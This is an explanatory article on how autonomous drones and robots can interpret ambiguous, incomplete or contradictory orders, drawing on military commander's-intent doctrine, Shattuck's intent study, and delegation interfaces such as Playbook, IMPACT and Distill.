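# How autonomous systems can recognise unclear orders, distracted operators and a commander's intent

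## What a machine must work out from an order and from the person giving it

Autonomous systems are machines, such as drones, mobile robots and self-driving vehicles, that carry out at least part of a job without a person steering each movement. A tasking is an order or request given to one of these machines, and the operator is the person who gives it or watches over the machine afterwards. Older remote-controlled vehicles needed constant manual control. Newer ones accept a destination, an area drawn on a map or a sentence in plain English, and software works out the remaining details.

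The software has to work out what the operator wants, and the wording of an order is seldom enough to establish this. It also has to judge whether the operator is in a fit state to notice a mistake or answer a question. Work on these problems draws on robotics, human-factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines) and military doctrine. Military doctrine is relevant because armies have long had to give orders to people who will be out of reach when the plan fails.

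### One order to a drone team

Suppose a canoeist has gone missing on a flooded river, and the rescue leader types an order to four camera drones: "Search the river near the bridge and stay clear of the school." A volunteer who knew the town would probably set off at once, but the drones' software first has to work out whether she means one bank, both banks or only the water. "Near" could mean within 200 metres of the bridge or within two kilometres. "Stay clear of the school" could rule out flying over the roof, filming the playground or making noise within earshot. The order has no end time. The river may also bend so close to the school that no drone can film that stretch without breaking the second half of the order.

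The leader also doesn't say why the drones should avoid the school, and how they should avoid it depends on the reason. If a helicopter is about to land on the playing field, the drones must keep out of its approach path, but their cameras can point anywhere. If she is worried about the children's privacy, the drones only need to keep their cameras off the children.

An order is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings that call for different actions. If the town has two bridges fifty metres apart, the drones will cover both whichever one she meant, so the double meaning does not make the order ambiguous. An order is incomplete when it leaves out something the system needs to choose an action, such as the finishing time here. The leader can clear up an ambiguity with a word because there are only a few readings to choose from. When something is missing, the machine has no such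 list and has to fill in a value, usually a default that a programmer chose months earlier.

Some gaps in an order are deliberate. In ADP 6-0, its 2019 doctrine publication on mission command, the U.S. Army tells commanders never to repeat in an order what standard procedures cover or what the force commonly understands. It also reprints a rule from its 1939 field regulations that the writer should fit an order to the "intelligence and understanding of the recipient". By that standard, the leader's sentence can be complete for a volunteer who knows that searches stop at dusk but incomplete for a drone without that default.

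An order is contradictory when its parts cannot all hold at once. This is easier to see in symbols. Let R be the set of river stretches the leader wants searched, and d the distance she wants kept from the school. The order then amounts to two conditions:

- at every moment t of the flight, distance(drone at t, school) ≥ d
- for every stretch r in R, there is some moment t at which the camera covers r

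If any stretch in R is visible only from closer than d, no flight can meet both conditions. The machine can't detect this conflict from the wording of the order alone, because it depends on the map and on values of d and R that the leader never gave. The conditions may be compatible if d is 50 metres but incompatible if it is 150.

The two conditions also differ in kind. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, Quartey (2026) gives the example of a household robot carrying a book to the sofa. A description of the final state can express that requirement, but not the further requirement to avoid part of the room on the way. Quartey points to temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as ordering and avoidance. A drone whose software checked only the final state could fly over the school roof and still record a success.

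There are two other kinds of faulty order. An order is impossible when its demands are consistent but the machine cannot meet them, for example because fog covers the water. An order is overtaken by events if it was sound when given but the situation has since changed, for example because the canoeist's phone has connected to a mast three kilometres downstream.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) opens with a fictional story that shows such faults from the subordinate's side. A battalion commander, following his units on a screen, orders a platoon to turn up a small valley that looks like a perfect approach on the map. The lieutenant there is looking at a thicket of thorns, and one of her squads has already found a better route 200 yards ahead. Later, a captain learns from a helicopter pilot that an enemy column is driving through ground that his own side had judged impassable.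 He gives up his assigned objectives, keeps the aim of finding and destroying the main enemy force, and tries to radio his battalion commander for agreement. In both episodes, the person who gave the order could not see what was wrong with it. Like the lieutenant, a drone over the river has a better view of the ground than the leader does, but it has far less information about what the leader wants.

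### Movement, task, goal and purpose

How much a machine has to infer depends on the level at which a person directs it.

| Level | What the leader might tell a drone | What the software still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | "Climb to 60 metres and fly 100 metres north." | Motor speeds, balance in the wind |
| Task | "Film the east bank from the bridge to the weir." | Route, height, speed, camera angle |
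| Goal | "Find the canoeist." | Where to look first, what counts as a find, when to give up |
| Purpose | "Get the canoeist to hospital alive without holding up the evacuation at the school." | Which goals serve that end, and when to drop one for another |

The leader's order falls somewhere between task and goal, since it names an activity (searching) but not the result. Each step up the table leaves more to infer, because any statement at one level is compatible with many at the level below. A drone could film the east bank by dozens of routes. Filming the east bank is one of many ways to look for a canoeist, and getting the canoeist to hospital might require a drone to stop searching and light up a landing spot. Mistakes at higher levels also take longer to notice. An operator sees within a second that a drone is flying south instead of north, but a drone whose software has inferred the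 wrong purpose may search competently for half an hour in a place that doesn't matter.

An order that states its purpose stays useful longer than a movement command, which fails as soon as a tree blocks the path. The U.S. Marine Corps divides every mission into a task and an intent, which is the reason for the task. It ranks the intent higher because a change in the situation can make the task obsolete while the reason still holds. Giving orders this way also lets one operator direct several drones, since nobody can steer four by hand at once.

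### Commander's intent

Armies have a set form for stating a purpose, called commander's intent. The U.S. Army defines it as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the desired military end state. It is meant to let subordinates achieve that result without further orders, even when the operation does not go as planned. The definition names only purpose and end state, but the Army goes on to describe three parts that a commander may include.

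In a commander's intent, the purpose explains why the operation is happening, in relation to what the next commander up is trying to do. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do to reach the end state. They aren't tied to any particular unit, so anyone can fall back on them when the plan no longer fits. The end state is the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends, covering the commander's own force in relation to the enemy, the terrain and civilians. The intent should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can easily remember. Subordinates may use their initiative only within the limits it sets.

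For the river, the leader might write that the purpose is to get the canoeist to hospital alive while the school goes on working as an evacuation centre. The key tasks are for the drones to view the water and both banks down to the weir before dark, and to keep the playing field open for the air ambulance. In the end state, the canoeist is with medics, the drones are on the ground and the field is clear. These few dozen extra words specify which banks to view, how far to go and when to finish. They also explain why the school matters, so a drone has a reason to film the awkward bend while the sky is empty and to leave when the helicopter approaches. They do not specify d, so somebody still has to decide how many metres from a helicopter is enough.

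NATO's newest planning doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), keeps the same division of labour. It describes mission command as centralised intent with decentralised execution, and calls for staffs to write up the commander's chosen course in simple language "so the meaning is unmistakable". This is good advice, but wording alone probably can't achieve that. The U.S. Marine Corps puts more weight on the reader. It holds that people come to understand each other with few words through a common outlook and repeated practice, like members of a jazz band. Even officers do not always manage this, and a drone's software has usually had no practice with the particular leader giving the order.

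Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) go further in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, arguing that such machines cannot form a shared awareness of a situation with people. They say the machines lack a range of responses as wide as the range of situations they meet, the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and a feedback loop that works like pain and pleasure. Their argument is conceptual, and the second premise is less convincing now that language models routinely handle what-if questions. They make a stronger, more modest point that two parties can have the same information and still interpret it differently. Loading the leader's map onto the drone therefore does not give it the leader's idea of "near the bridge".

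### The person at the other end

The U.S. Army encourages subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it, unless the commander specifically forbids it. This saves a lot of time, but it means that silence counts as permission. The practice mostly works between people who know each other, because a lieutenant can usually tell whether the captain heard. A drone that sends "Moving to the west bank" and gets no reply can't tell whether its leader agrees or is on the phone with her back to the screen.

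The operator is working under supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the steps. She draws an area, watches four video feeds and steps in when something looks wrong. She can have almost nothing to do for twenty minutes and then far too much for one person.

Under shared control, a person and a machine control the same movement at the same time. For example, a pilot pushes the stick towards the bank while software bends the path away from a power line. The pilot may give no order in words, so the machine has to infer the aim from how the pilot moves the stick.

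Operator state means the operator's attention, workload and alertness at a given moment. A machine cannot observe these directly and has to estimate them from signs such as where the operator is looking or how long they take to reply. These signs are ambiguous, since an operator whose hand is still may be concentrating or asleep.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Suppose the drones' software spots nine people in ten on open water but only three in ten under trees. A leader who trusts it in both places will call off the search of the woods too early, while one who distrusts it in both will waste volunteers' time re-checking open water. The usual remedy for poorly calibrated trust is greater transparency, which is the degree to which a system shows the operator its plan, reasons and uncertainty, but this helps only if the operator has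 time to look.

### Four choices when in doubt

A machine that is still in doubt about an order can act on its best guess, look for more information, ask, or wait in a safe state.

The harm done by a wrong guess depends on whether anyone can undo it. A drone that searches the wrong river bank uses up a battery charge, perhaps 25 minutes of flight, and a person in cold water may not have that long. Flying into the path of the air ambulance is a far more serious mistake, so a sensible design would require the drone to be more certain of what an order means before taking that risk.

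Looking for more information takes time, as the U.S. Marine Corps says of any attempt to reduce uncertainty. It can also violate the order, if the drone has to fly up to the school to find out whether the playing field is empty. And it settles only facts about the world, so a camera can show that the bridge has collapsed but not which bridge the leader had in mind.

When an order is unclear, the machine needs to ask the operator a clarification question before acting. Asking takes the operator's attention and delays the machine until a reply comes. One question from one drone takes little attention, but five questions from each of four drones would leave the operator little time for anything else, and people in that position start pressing "yes" without reading. Designers have tried to set rules for when a question is worth asking. KnowNo, for example, has a robot ask when an instruction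 has several plausible readings.

Waiting usually carries some risk. While a drone hovers, its battery drains and the canoeist gets colder. The safe state also depends on the machine and the place. A drone can land in a field, but a car that stops dead in a motorway lane creates a new danger. Researchers call it abstention when a machine holds back from an instruction by asking a question, stating a doubt or declining.

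The drones can act on the clear part of the order before the unclear part is resolved. Every plausible reading includes the water directly under the bridge, so they can start there while the question about the banks is on the leader's screen.

U.S. Army doctrine tends to favour action, with urgency as the main consideration. If there is time, subordinates should report the new situation and recommend a course of action. When they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from their orders. If they are unsure whether to call or act, they should act, provided they can stay within the commander's intent. The Army adds that waiting for perfect intelligence may increase the risk.

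Copying this rule straight into a drone would be a mistake. The Army means it for a subordinate who already understands the intent and is unsure only whether to stop and call. A drone whose software cannot tell what the leader meant does not meet the proviso. The Army also prepares for the rule in training, where the consequences are low. Commanders let subordinates work out their own solutions, accept their good-faith mistakes and learn what each of them can do. A rescue team could do the same with its drones on a calm day, and would then have some idea which guesses to allow them in a flood.

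## An army exercise: how often officers understood their commander's intent

In the 1990s, US Army officer Lawrence Shattuck measured how well officers understood their commander's intent. His paper *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) describes an exercise in which four battalions wrote plans and then received news that disrupted those plans. Each battalion commander compared his subordinates' decisions with what he had expected. The commanders judged that the two matched about half the time. By a stricter count, they matched about a third of the time.

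### Two situation reports

A battalion has several hundred soldiers, divided into companies of perhaps a hundred, each under its own commander. Two of the battalions were armoured, one was mechanised infantry and one was a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received an order from brigade, the level above, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The battalion commanders and their staffs had a week to turn this into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The company commanders thought they were only practising how to write orders.

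An investigator read both sets of orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's overall intent. In the other, they had finished their mission easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that the intent statements contained enough information to guide a response in both situations.

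*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes an exercise in which battalion commanders said how they expected each company commander to respond to certain reports. The company commanders then received the same reports and reasoned aloud on videotape. The battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged the answers against their expectations.

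Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 responses. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53%) as matching their intent, but six of those were doubtful. In three, the company commander had misread the information and happened to choose the expected action, which was to stay put. In the other three, the action differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but he accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 responses (34%) matched. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives the two rates as 52% and 32%, which don't match the original counts.

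### Prediction and understanding

In his chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence researcher, questions how the responses were scored. The battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a response matched the action they had proposed themselves, but an intent is supposed to allow several actions. A company commander whose route is blocked might hold his ground or go to help a neighbouring company, and either might serve the battalion's purpose. If the battalion commander had proposed only one of these, the other would count as a failure.

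Including the three responses that commanders accepted as roughly right raises the count to 14 of 32, or 44%. Some of the 15 rejected responses may also have been within the commander's intent, but nobody checked. The three lucky matches should still be excluded, because an officer who misreads the situation but does the expected thing hasn't shown that he understood the intent.

Shattuck and Woods scored it this way because they wanted subordinates to respond as the commander would if he could see the situation through their eyes, which they call imparting presence. This standard has some merit, because a company that makes a sensible but unexpected move can still leave a gap in the line where its neighbours were counting on it. So the 34% is a useful measure of how well commanders could predict their officers, but it probably understates how many officers understood what the commander was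 trying to achieve.

The number is also very rough. If the 32 responses were independent, a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) would run from about 20% to 52%. They weren't independent, since each battalion commander wrote one intent statement and judged eight responses to it, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The exercise also had no comparison group of officers planning without an intent statement, so it can't show how much the statements helped.

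### What the officers did differently

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Time together made no significant difference to how often they matched. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is some evidence against the idea that familiarity alone brings understanding.

The officers reasoned aloud during the exercise. Those who matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Officers who did not match it generally didn't mention the intent statement.

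Shattuck found several other faults among the officers who missed their commander's intent. One decided to move his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way. A few would not act until they had more information. Others had been told about enemy units but did not consider them when assessing the battlefield. Some stuck to their assigned mission even though a major event nearby had put the battalion's larger aim at risk.

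These faults need different remedies. An officer who has miscalculated how long a move takes may still understand the intent, in which case a better intent statement won't help him. Nor will it help a drone that has the right goal, to reach the canoeist quickly, but the wrong figure for its battery.

Officers and their commanders also disagreed about what military terms meant. Shattuck gives the example of "delay", an operation in which a force gives up ground to slow the enemy. Two officers could agree that a company should delay the enemy but disagree about how long it should hold before falling back. Neither would have reason to ask, because each would think the word was clear.

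### What goes into an intent statement

Commanders don't always make their intent easy to understand. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements in the early 1990s and found that they ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Holder recounts that many did not follow the Army's guidance on content and structure.

A brigade commander at the National Training Center in California wrote one of the long intent statements. He was proud of his statements, but most of this one told each unit which hill to secure, which route to block or which enemy force to destroy. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, the brigade commander answered in some frustration that if the battalion got its part wrong, another task force would not get through. This was arguably a better statement of intent than the written one, because it gave the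 battalion commander the reason for his task.

Shattuck and Woods distinguish between prescribing a path and describing an end state. A commander who prescribes a path sets out every step, perhaps with a contingency plan for an obstacle he has foreseen. If he instead describes the end state and the limits on reaching it, the subordinate has a range of acceptable solutions and can look for a new route when an unforeseen obstacle appears. Such obstacles can be common. In an earlier field study they cite, technicians worked with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and the correct solution departed from the planned procedure in 78% of cases.

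An experiment supports giving subordinates more general guidance than a list of actions. *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) compared two kinds of intent statement in a simulated law-enforcement task. One prescribed the commander's preferred actions, and the other gave values for ranking actions, such as how much weight to put on risk or cost. When the mission changed unexpectedly, commanders and subordinates agreed more about what to do if the statement had given values.

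In the search for the missing canoeist, a prescriptive statement might be "If fog covers the west bank, search the east bank." Even a leader who hadn't thought of fog could write a statement of values, such as "Finding the canoeist quickly matters more than saving batteries, but keeping the helicopter's path clear matters more than either."

Winner and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which avoids some of the trouble with a simple match. In a common version, Spearman's, a commander and a subordinate each rank the same n actions, d is the difference between the two ranks given to an action, and

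ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a commander ranks four actions A, B, C, D and a subordinate ranks them B, A, C, D. The ranks of A and B each differ by 1 and the others match, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The subordinate would fail a test that compared only first choices, despite having nearly the same priorities as the commander.

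### Four stages, and briefing back

Shattuck divides the sharing of intent into four stages:

- Formulation: the senior commander decides on the purpose and puts it into words.
- Communication: the senior commander gets those words across to the subordinates.
- Interpretation: the subordinates work out what the words require in the situation they face.
- Implementation: they choose an action and carry it out.

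He considered all four equally important but found that army schools taught mainly formulation. Students wrote intent statements and briefed them to an instructor, with almost no chance to practise the rest. Interpretation is especially hard to teach because the commander writes the statement before the battle, and subordinates need it only when events differ from what the commander expected.

Soldiers have a standard check on communication, called a backbrief. After receiving an order, the subordinate presents his own plan to the commander, who listens for signs of misunderstanding. This is a better test than repeating the order, since someone can repeat "delay the enemy" word for word with the wrong definition in mind. A plan that has the company leaving its position an hour too early would give the mistake away. (Machines can show operators their reading of an order in a similar way.)

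The company commanders in this exercise had all briefed their orders back, but two-thirds of the responses still failed the stricter count. This is probably because a backbrief covers the plan, and the situation reports described circumstances in which the plan no longer worked. A commander can approve every step of a subordinate's plan without learning what the subordinate would do if the second step became impossible.

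Shattuck and Woods therefore suggest checking understanding with hypothetical situations. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tried something similar with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each leader described a scenario, asked "what if" questions and discussed the reasons behind the answers. After 45 to 75 minutes, the subordinates' answers on a questionnaire were closer to their leader's than before, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from an hour's conversation on any subject, or from taking the questionnaire twice. Still, the method takes little time and seems worth copying with machines. A rescue leader could ask the drones' software what it would do if the bridge collapsed, and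 correct the answer before a real rescue.

### From company commanders to robots

The 34% rate is a poor benchmark for a robot because it depended on how surprising the situation reports were and how narrowly the battalion commanders judged the answers. An easier pair of reports would have raised it. The officers also shared years of training that a robot doesn't have. A robot is unlikely to lose the intent statement from its memory, but it may fail for other reasons.

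The exercise's procedure is more applicable to autonomous systems than the percentage it produced. A designer can give a machine an order, let it plan, introduce an event the plan doesn't cover and compare its choice with what the operator expected. It would be sensible to ask the operator separately whether the choice would serve the order's purpose, the question Stewart found missing.

In another exercise reported in Stouffer and Farley, Andrew Leggatt asked more than 100 members of a multinational headquarters, spread over several countries, to mark statements about their commander's intent as true or false. The groups closest to the commander in the organisation did best, but only because they were better at spotting the false statements. Commanders seldom spell out what they don't want. Klein found such guidance in only five of the 35 US Army intent statements he examined. A machine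 that can correctly list the leader's goals may therefore still fail to recognise what she would object to, so it could also be tested on false statements about her intent.

Holder reviewed this research to work out what soldiers might expect from robots that follow intent, and set out seven types of behaviour in rough order of difficulty.

| Type | Example | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | "Go to Waypoint 1 and watch." | A list of commands, a route and a map |
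| 2. Ambiguous reference | "Go behind the parked car." | A way to tell which car, and behind it from whose viewpoint |
| 3. Performance condition | "Go there undetected." | Knowledge of terrain and lines of sight |
| 4. Determining the task | "Search the buildings in this area for threats." | Knowledge of what counts as a threat and where to look |
| 5. Adapting the task | The robot breaks off scouting to help a wounded soldier. | An order of priorities, and signs that the situation has changed |
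| 6. Several people | Two soldiers make conflicting requests. | Knowledge of each person's role, and a rule for whose request comes first |
| 7. No regular human input | The robot stays on duty in a town and picks its own tasks to serve a stated end state. | Goals like those in a commander's intent, and a model of risks and rewards |

In types 1 to 3, the soldier still says what to do, and the robot works out some of the details. For the parked car, it might use where the soldier is looking or pointing. To go undetected, a simple robot could follow a rule such as staying close to buildings, while a more capable one would work out who could see it from where. In type 4, the robot has to choose its own actions and decide how sure it must be that an alley is clear before moving on.

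Both situation reports in the army exercise required type 5, because the officers had to notice that their assigned task no longer fitted the situation and find another that served the same purpose. Type 6 is somewhat separate from the other types, since a robot could take very simple commands from several people and still be unable to tell what each person means by "over there".

Holder argues that a real test of intent starts at type 4, because the lower types leave the robot too little freedom. This seems right for initiative, but misunderstandings can do damage well below that level. A robot that goes behind the wrong car has misunderstood the soldier, however simple the order was. On the scale, a robot can ask for clarification at any level, but it first has to notice that it needs to ask, and about what.

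The scale comes from a review of the literature and conversations with practitioners, and Holder expects the order of difficulty to vary between applications. Holder also thought that robots would not soon be able to use much of the unspoken knowledge that soldiers share, and that designers would have to turn the necessary parts into rules. Language models have since made much general knowledge available to machines, but not a particular commander's priorities. The operator still has to state those or the machine has to learn them, and if stating them takes too long, the robot is no longer worth using.

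Even the laboratory's own researchers meant different things by intent. When Holder asked colleagues on the project to define it, most talked about details such as location, speed and urgency, and at one point only one reply had mentioned a mission's purpose. Holder answered with an example from another project, in which a robot was sent to the back door of a building to watch for people. The robot was slow, and an enemy ran past it along the side of the building before it reached the door. It did not report him, because its task was to watch the door and nobody had given it the larger aim of reporting anyone who escaped from the back.

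## Playbook and IMPACT: directing vehicles by named plays and stated goals

An operator and a machine can agree on part of an order's meaning long before the operator gives the order. Playbook, an approach developed by the human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman with colleagues, does this with a library of named plays. The name comes from team sports, where a coach can set a whole team moving with a word or two because the players learned the play in training, though each player still decides how to get round an opponent. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied the idea to teams of unmanned vehicles.

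### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* that this kind of delegation requires a hierarchy of tasks that supervisor and subordinates share. A play is at the top of the hierarchy and consists of tasks, which in turn consist of movements. Each task has settings, such as a place, a height or a time limit. The operator can choose how much detail to give in each order. She can call the play by name and leave the settings to the planner, the software that works out the routes. She can also fix some settings herself, or go further down the hierarchy and draw part of a route by hand.

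Suppose the rescue leader's drones have a play called "search river". Its tasks are to fly to the river, film the banks, report anyone in sight and fly home. The leader fixes four settings and leaves the rest open.

| Setting | Value | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch of river | Bridge to weir, 2 km | Leader |
| What to film | Both banks | Leader |
| Time limit for filming | 10 minutes from launch | Leader |
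| Distance from the school | At least 150 m | Leader |
| Filming speed | 4 m/s | Default in the play |
| Drones | Two, each with at least 14 minutes' charge | Planner |
| Routes | One drone along each bank | Planner |

The planner uses the time limit to work out how many drones to send. The two banks total 4 km, so a single drone filming at 4 m/s would need 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. Two drones would each need 500 seconds, plus a minute to reach the bridge, and would finish in 9 minutes 20 seconds. The flight home adds a little over four minutes, so the planner doesn't choose a drone that has only 12 minutes of charge left.

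It then checks the routes against the school. Suppose a drone must come within 40 metres of the bank to spot a person under the trees, and the school is 80 metres from the east bank at the nearest point. Let b be a point on the bank and |b − s| its distance from the school. A drone filming b can be at most |b − s| + 40 metres from the school, so the planner can satisfy the call only if

|b − s| + 40 ≥ 150 for every point b on the bank

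This fails wherever the bank runs within 110 metres of the school. If the bank is roughly straight there, the drones will miss a stretch 2√(110² − 80²) ≈ 151 metres long.

A bare "play unavailable" would not show the leader which of her four settings to change. A better report would mark the missing stretch on her map and offer her two options, cutting the distance to 120 metres or sending volunteers to walk that part of the bank. DeKoven and Murphy (2006), in *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems*, list constructive feedback and useful alternatives among the requirements for the control systems they were designing for the US Army. They also want people to be able to leave part of a plan open and fill it in later. The leader could then launch the west-bank drone at once and decide about the bend while it flies.

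The planner still has no information about why the school matters, but the play did make the leader put a number on "stay clear".

### RoboFlag: plays and manual control

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple version of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays, steer the robots by setting waypoints (points on the map for a robot to pass through), or do both.

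In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. Plays ought to help most in this situation, since a participant has to redirect several robots quickly. In the second experiment, participants did best when they could mix plays with manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. Manual control presumably helped when no play quite suited the situation.

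The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the commands were and in whether a participant could assign a play to one robot or to several. The more flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight.

The likely reason is a shortage of time. Suppose each robot needs a 15-second manual correction every 90 seconds. Four robots then take up 60 of the operator's every 90 seconds, which is busy but possible, while eight would need 120. Fine control is of little use once the corrections need more time than the operator has. Automation could take on more of the work as the operator gets busier, and *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) proposes delegation as a basis for such systems.

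Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model of the operator's tasks and ran it many times with random variation. Its estimates of how workload changed between interfaces closely matched the experimental results. Before building anything, a designer could use such a model to roughly estimate how many vehicles one person can handle.

### IMPACT: one operator and twelve vehicles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led a larger test of plays with IMPACT, a prototype control station. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) describe how a single operator used the station to manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a military base.

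An IMPACT operator only has to choose a type of play and a place, such as air surveillance of a certain building. A software agent then recommends a vehicle by comparing travel time, fuel use and conditions such as the weather, and a planner finds the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones. The operator can add facts the software may lack, such as poor visibility when she sees fog coming in, which may change the vehicle or sensor the software picks. She can also steer a vehicle by hand.

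The first experiment was a 20-minute trial with 13 plays and six vehicles. Six of the seven volunteers finished it. Three of the seven had flown drones, and the other four were from the Air Force's security forces. The trial served mainly to find faults in the design. For example, the touchscreen often missed finger presses, and nobody managed to complete a play by touch.

In the second experiment, eight people with military experience each worked through four one-hour missions with 12 vehicles, split equally between air, ground and sea. They used IMPACT, with 25 plays, for two of the missions and a conventional control station without plays for the other two. With IMPACT they did better on several measures of mission performance and needed significantly fewer mouse clicks. They also rated it more usable.

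This is encouraging, but eight people is a small sample. IMPACT also gave them several new aids at once, so the comparison can't show how much the plays contributed. A rescue leader would probably not have the full day of training that the participants received, or the separate sensor operator who watched the vehicles' video for them.

IMPACT also let operators speak their commands, but in the second experiment they made only three of 388 play calls by voice and the rest with the mouse. The speech software got about 23% of words wrong even when operators used phrases it was built to accept. If errors were independent, it would get a four-word command entirely right only about a third of the time (0.77⁴ ≈ 0.35). Two of the operators who spoke a command forgot to confirm it and went on to other work, so their spoken calls took 14 minutes on average to complete.

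Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence against spoken commands today. But the mouse had another advantage that better recognition doesn't remove, which is that a click on the map shows exactly which building the operator means, while "the building by the gate" may be ambiguous. Operators did mostly choose speech for questions such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest, where speaking was usually the quickest way to get an answer.

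### Writing down how to do the job

Plays mainly specify what a vehicle should do. Given a play called "watch door", Holder's robot would still have ignored the man who ran past. Some researchers have tried to tell machines what the operator cares about beyond the task.

*Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020), a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, separates what an operator intends to do from how the operator intends the team to do it. Schneider found much research on the first and remarkably little on the second. Earlier "associate" systems, tried on aircraft and helicopters, inferred a pilot's goals from the pilot's actions. But they did not show the pilot what they had inferred, and their designers assumed that the pilot would want to reach a goal by the programmed methods.

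Schneider's framework, Operationalized Intent, consists mainly of a hierarchy of quality goals, which are standards for doing the job well, ranked by priority, and a list of constraints on how the team may act. For the river search, the quality goals might include speed, thorough coverage and saving batteries, and a constraint might be to keep out of the helicopter's approach path. The order of the goals can change during a mission. Saving batteries matters more after an hour of searching than at the start, and much less once a drone has spotted a red jacket in the water.

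To test whether software could follow such changes, Schneider ran simulated missions with remotely piloted aircraft and introduced events meant to shift the operators' priorities. The operators ranked their goals repeatedly, and an existing algorithm estimated those rankings from data about the mission. Schneider calls its accuracy "heuristically acceptable", meaning that it passed thresholds he had set by rule of thumb. Requiring an exact match would be harsh, since nine goals can be ranked in 362,880 ways. Still, the thresholds don't show whether operators would have been happy with an aircraft that acted on the estimates.

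A machine could also learn the constraints. Spelling them out for each order is slow, as Haije (2019) points out in *Learning Human Intention for Taskable Agents*. It may also be impossible, because the number of constraints grows very quickly in complex surroundings and people often don't know exactly what they want in every situation. Police filming a city festival and soldiers scouting in combat might give a drone the same short command and expect very different flights.

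In Haije's pilot study, three participants taught a simulated reconnaissance drone by setting constraints for the same kind of task in various contexts. Haije then trained a separate model for each person and scored it by F1, which combines two measures of accuracy. Precision, P, is the share of the model's constraints that the person wanted. Recall, R, is the share of the person's constraints that the model found. Then

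F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The models reached an average F1 of 0.95 from 128 data points when they had information about the context, and 0.60 when they didn't. If a participant wanted 20 constraints and the model produced 20, a score of 0.95 would mean that 19 were right, and a score of 0.60 would mean that 12 were.

So these three people's preferences depended on context, and a model that ignored it got many of their constraints wrong. Three participants in one simulated task can't show much about anyone else. F1 also treats every constraint as equally important, so a drone with a score of 0.95 might miss only the rule about the helicopter, which the leader would consider a serious error.

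Constraints and priorities still leave open what a machine may decide without asking. In *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, McDermott and Folds (2022) propose a language meant to cover this, called RECITAL (Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent and Transfer of Authority Language). They illustrate it with a Tesla driver who lets the car change lanes without waiting for the turn signal. The owner's manual contains the rules, the driver's choice between cautious and aggressive lane changes expresses intent, and letting the car change lanes without the signal transfers authority to it.

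McDermott and Folds think control systems often fail because intent, rules and authority reach people and machines separately. A drone in the river search might have the leader's purpose in one file, the no-fly distance in another, and no instruction on whether it may leave the east bank without permission. RECITAL puts all three in one place, which seems sensible, but it is so far a conceptual model with a prototype interface. McDermott and Folds support it with worked examples, which don't show that operators would make fewer mistakes with it.

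### Distill: cutting an order down to what matters

People often give machines too much detail. A nurse might tell a hospital robot to fetch medicine from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it will follow the list to room 1201 and then come back. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, built a web tool to help people remove such steps. It has five phases:

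1. The user describes the task in ordinary language.
2. The user builds a list of steps from a menu of actions.
3. The software removes any step that the robot's planner would add by itself when needed, and the user can put steps back.
4. For each remaining step, the user chooses whether the robot must perform that exact action or only achieve its result.
5. The user marks which steps can happen in any order.

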